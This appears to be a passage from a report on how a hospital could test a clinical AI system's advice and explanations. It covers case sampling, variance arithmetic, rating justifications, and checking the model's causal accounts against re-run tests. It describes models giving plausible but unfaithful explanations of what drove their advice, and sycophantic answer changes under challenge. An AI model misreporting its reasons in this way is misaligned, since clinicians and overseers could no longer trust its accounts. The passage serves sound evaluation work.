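The first step is choosing the cases, and neither the supplier nor the staff who bought the system should do it. Several studies of models have selected cases at random. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, drew 507 written scenarios at random from 5,107 in Kenya. *Assessing the Accuracy of Diagnostic Capabilities of Large Language Models* drew its cases from a medical school's teaching collection. Brodeur and colleagues came closer to hospital practice by using 79 randomly selected emergency patients, although they asked o1 for fresh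 second opinions.

A hospital can draw cases from the log of advice its system has given. These cases have another advantage over published ones, which the model may have seen in training. Rao and colleagues could not rule this out. The hospital should first group the log by type of problem and then draw from each group, so that a few hundred sore throats don't leave too little room in the sample for patients with breathlessness.

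Random cases alone would contain few mistakes. If the system gives bad advice to 2% of patients, 40 random cases have only a 55% chance of including even one of those patients (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). The hospital should therefore add perhaps 20 cases in which it already knows the advice was wrong, drawn from complaints, incident reports and patients who came back sicker.

The hospital must count the two sets separately. One mistake in 40 random cases suggests an error rate of 2.5%. Adding the 20 known mistakes would raise that to 35%, but only because the hospital chose those cases for their mistakes. The examiners and raters shouldn't know which set a case came from.

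Someone also has to decide whether each piece of advice was right. A panel of doctors could do this from the record as it stood at the time, before reading the model's explanation or learning what happened to the patient, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. The doctors won't always agree. Agha and colleagues had a panel write seven cases and dropped two because the panel could not agree unanimously on the ideal answer. Dropping them makes sense for a test with a single standard, but a hospital should keep its disputed cases because the quality of the reasoning matters most in them.

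It is tempting to use a few cases and question the model about them many times, because repetition is nearly free. Suppose scores vary between cases with variance C, and between repeated answers on the same case with variance R. With n cases and m answers to each:

variance of the average = C/n + R/(n × m)

If C and R are equal, ten cases with one answer each give a variance of 0.20 × C. Asking ten times about each case reduces this to 0.11 × C, but using 20 cases with one answer each reduces it slightly more, to 0.10 × C. Repetition can't make up for a narrow choice of cases, but it is still worth doing because some reasons appear in only some of a model's explanations.

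### Asking the questions

Before anyone questions the model, the hospital should freeze the exact input, model version and settings for each case, along with the marking rules. Agha and colleagues fixed their model versions on 1 June, months before they planned to generate any answers. A hospital that can't get the original version from its supplier should leave the case out or state that the answers came from a successor model.

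The examiner then prepares one question about the justification, "Why is this the right decision for this patient?", and another about the causes, "Which parts of the material you received led to this recommendation?" The examiner asks each question ten times, returning each time to the point just after the recommendation. A reason with a 30% chance of appearing in any one explanation has a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of ten.

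Neither question should mention the referral letter or any other suspected influence, because the model might then cite it only because the question mentioned it. Challenges come last, and each needs the same controls for sycophancy as any other test of whether a model changes its answer.

### Scoring the justification

An Emory University form for assessing trainee psychiatrists is a useful starting point. The assessor first tells the trainee that the aim is to evaluate "your reasoning process, not the appropriateness or accuracy of your treatment recommendations". The trainee describes the patient and then the treatment plan, for up to five minutes each. The assessor then asks eleven questions, each tied to a skill, and circles the option that matches the answer. For the question about risks and benefits, the options are "Did Not Incorporate Skill", "Weighs Factors" and "Other".

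The form credits trainees for good reasoning whether or not the decision turned out well. It would need some changes for a model, because its questions often name the skill they are testing. One asks which ethical dilemmas the trainee considered and what the trainee did about them. A model can produce an ethical dilemma when asked, even if none influenced its advice. Raters should therefore record whether a skill appeared in the original advice, in reply to an open question, or only after a question that named it, and give the most credit when it appeared in the original advice.

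They should also list false statements separately, which the Emory form doesn't require. In the Boston study, about one in seven of GPT-4's responses contained incorrect reasoning, which the R-IDEA score alone would not have revealed. Subtracting points for errors would still largely hide them, because a long answer could make up the lost points elsewhere. The form's question about how the trainee's biases may have affected the plan belongs in the causal score instead.

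Two clinicians should rate each justification without seeing the results of the re-run tests. At 15 to 20 minutes per rating, they would need a combined 300 to 400 hours to rate all ten justifications for each of 60 cases, or 30 to 40 hours to rate one chosen at random from each case. A model could read the rest and send the clinicians any that contained something new, provided that it had done well with the planted errors.

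### Scoring the causal account

Raters can't judge the causal account by reading it, since the most plausible account may be the least faithful. The hospital needs to compare it with the results of re-running the case. For each case, someone who hasn't seen the model's explanations lists the items that might have influenced its advice, and the hospital runs the case with and without each item. A second person, who hasn't seen the results of those runs, notes which items the model cited in at least half of its ten accounts.

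With five items in each of the 40 random cases, the (invented) results might look like this:

| | Removing the item changed the advice | No detectable change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cited the item | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Model did not cite the item | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The model cited 30 of the 50 items that mattered (60%) and 70 of the 150 that made no detectable difference (47%). The gap is 13 percentage points, with a 95% range from about −2 to 29, so the model's accounts may contain no information about what influenced it. The range would be wider if the hospital allowed for items from the same case being related.

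The hospital should score an outsider, such as a doctor who sees only the record and the advice, in the same way. If the doctor identifies the important items as well as the model does, clinicians gain nothing by asking the model.

Some items will remain uncertain, because 20 runs can miss a small effect and one finding can substitute for another. Counting these items as unresolved is better than marking the model wrong. The random cases would take 4,800 runs (40 cases, six versions of each, 20 runs per version), which is a modest amount of computing, but managing the runs would require software.

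### What each result would allow a hospital to do

The two scores should stay separate, because averaging them would give a persuasive but unfaithful system the same mark as one that faithfully reported bad reasons. The hospital should decide in advance what counts as passing each. It should apply the results to a type of case, such as breathless adults with referral letters, because a single patient gives too little evidence.

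| | Causal account agrees with re-run tests | Causal account disagrees with re-run tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound justification** | Clinicians may use the explanation both to assess the advice and to anticipate when it would change, for this type of case | Clinicians may weigh the reasons as they would a textbook's, but should not assume that the advice depended on them |
| **Weak justification** | Clinicians should not follow the advice on the strength of its reasons, but engineers can use the account to find the fault | Clinicians should ignore the explanation, and the hospital should consider withdrawing the system for this type of case |

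The breathless man's explanation belongs in the top right. A doctor can confirm the fever and crackles at the bedside, but can't conclude that the system would have noticed their absence. Until the hospital knows how much the letter affects the system's advice, it could have the system give its advice before seeing the letter and again afterwards.

A system in the bottom left would recommend discharge and correctly explain that it did so because the letter said "likely chest infection". That explanation is useful to an engineer because it identifies what to change, and the hospital can rerun the same cases to see whether the change worked.

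A sound justification doesn't make the advice correct, because a system could reason well from a record that omitted a crucial fact. The panel's verdicts therefore have to be reported alongside both scores. If the justifications for cases with known mistakes score as highly as the rest, clinicians can't rely on the quality of an explanation to identify bad advice.

The results would apply only to the version the hospital tested. When the supplier replaces the model, the hospital can repeat the re-run tests on the same cases in a day or so. It can wait for the clinicians' ratings before letting anyone rely on the new model's explanations.
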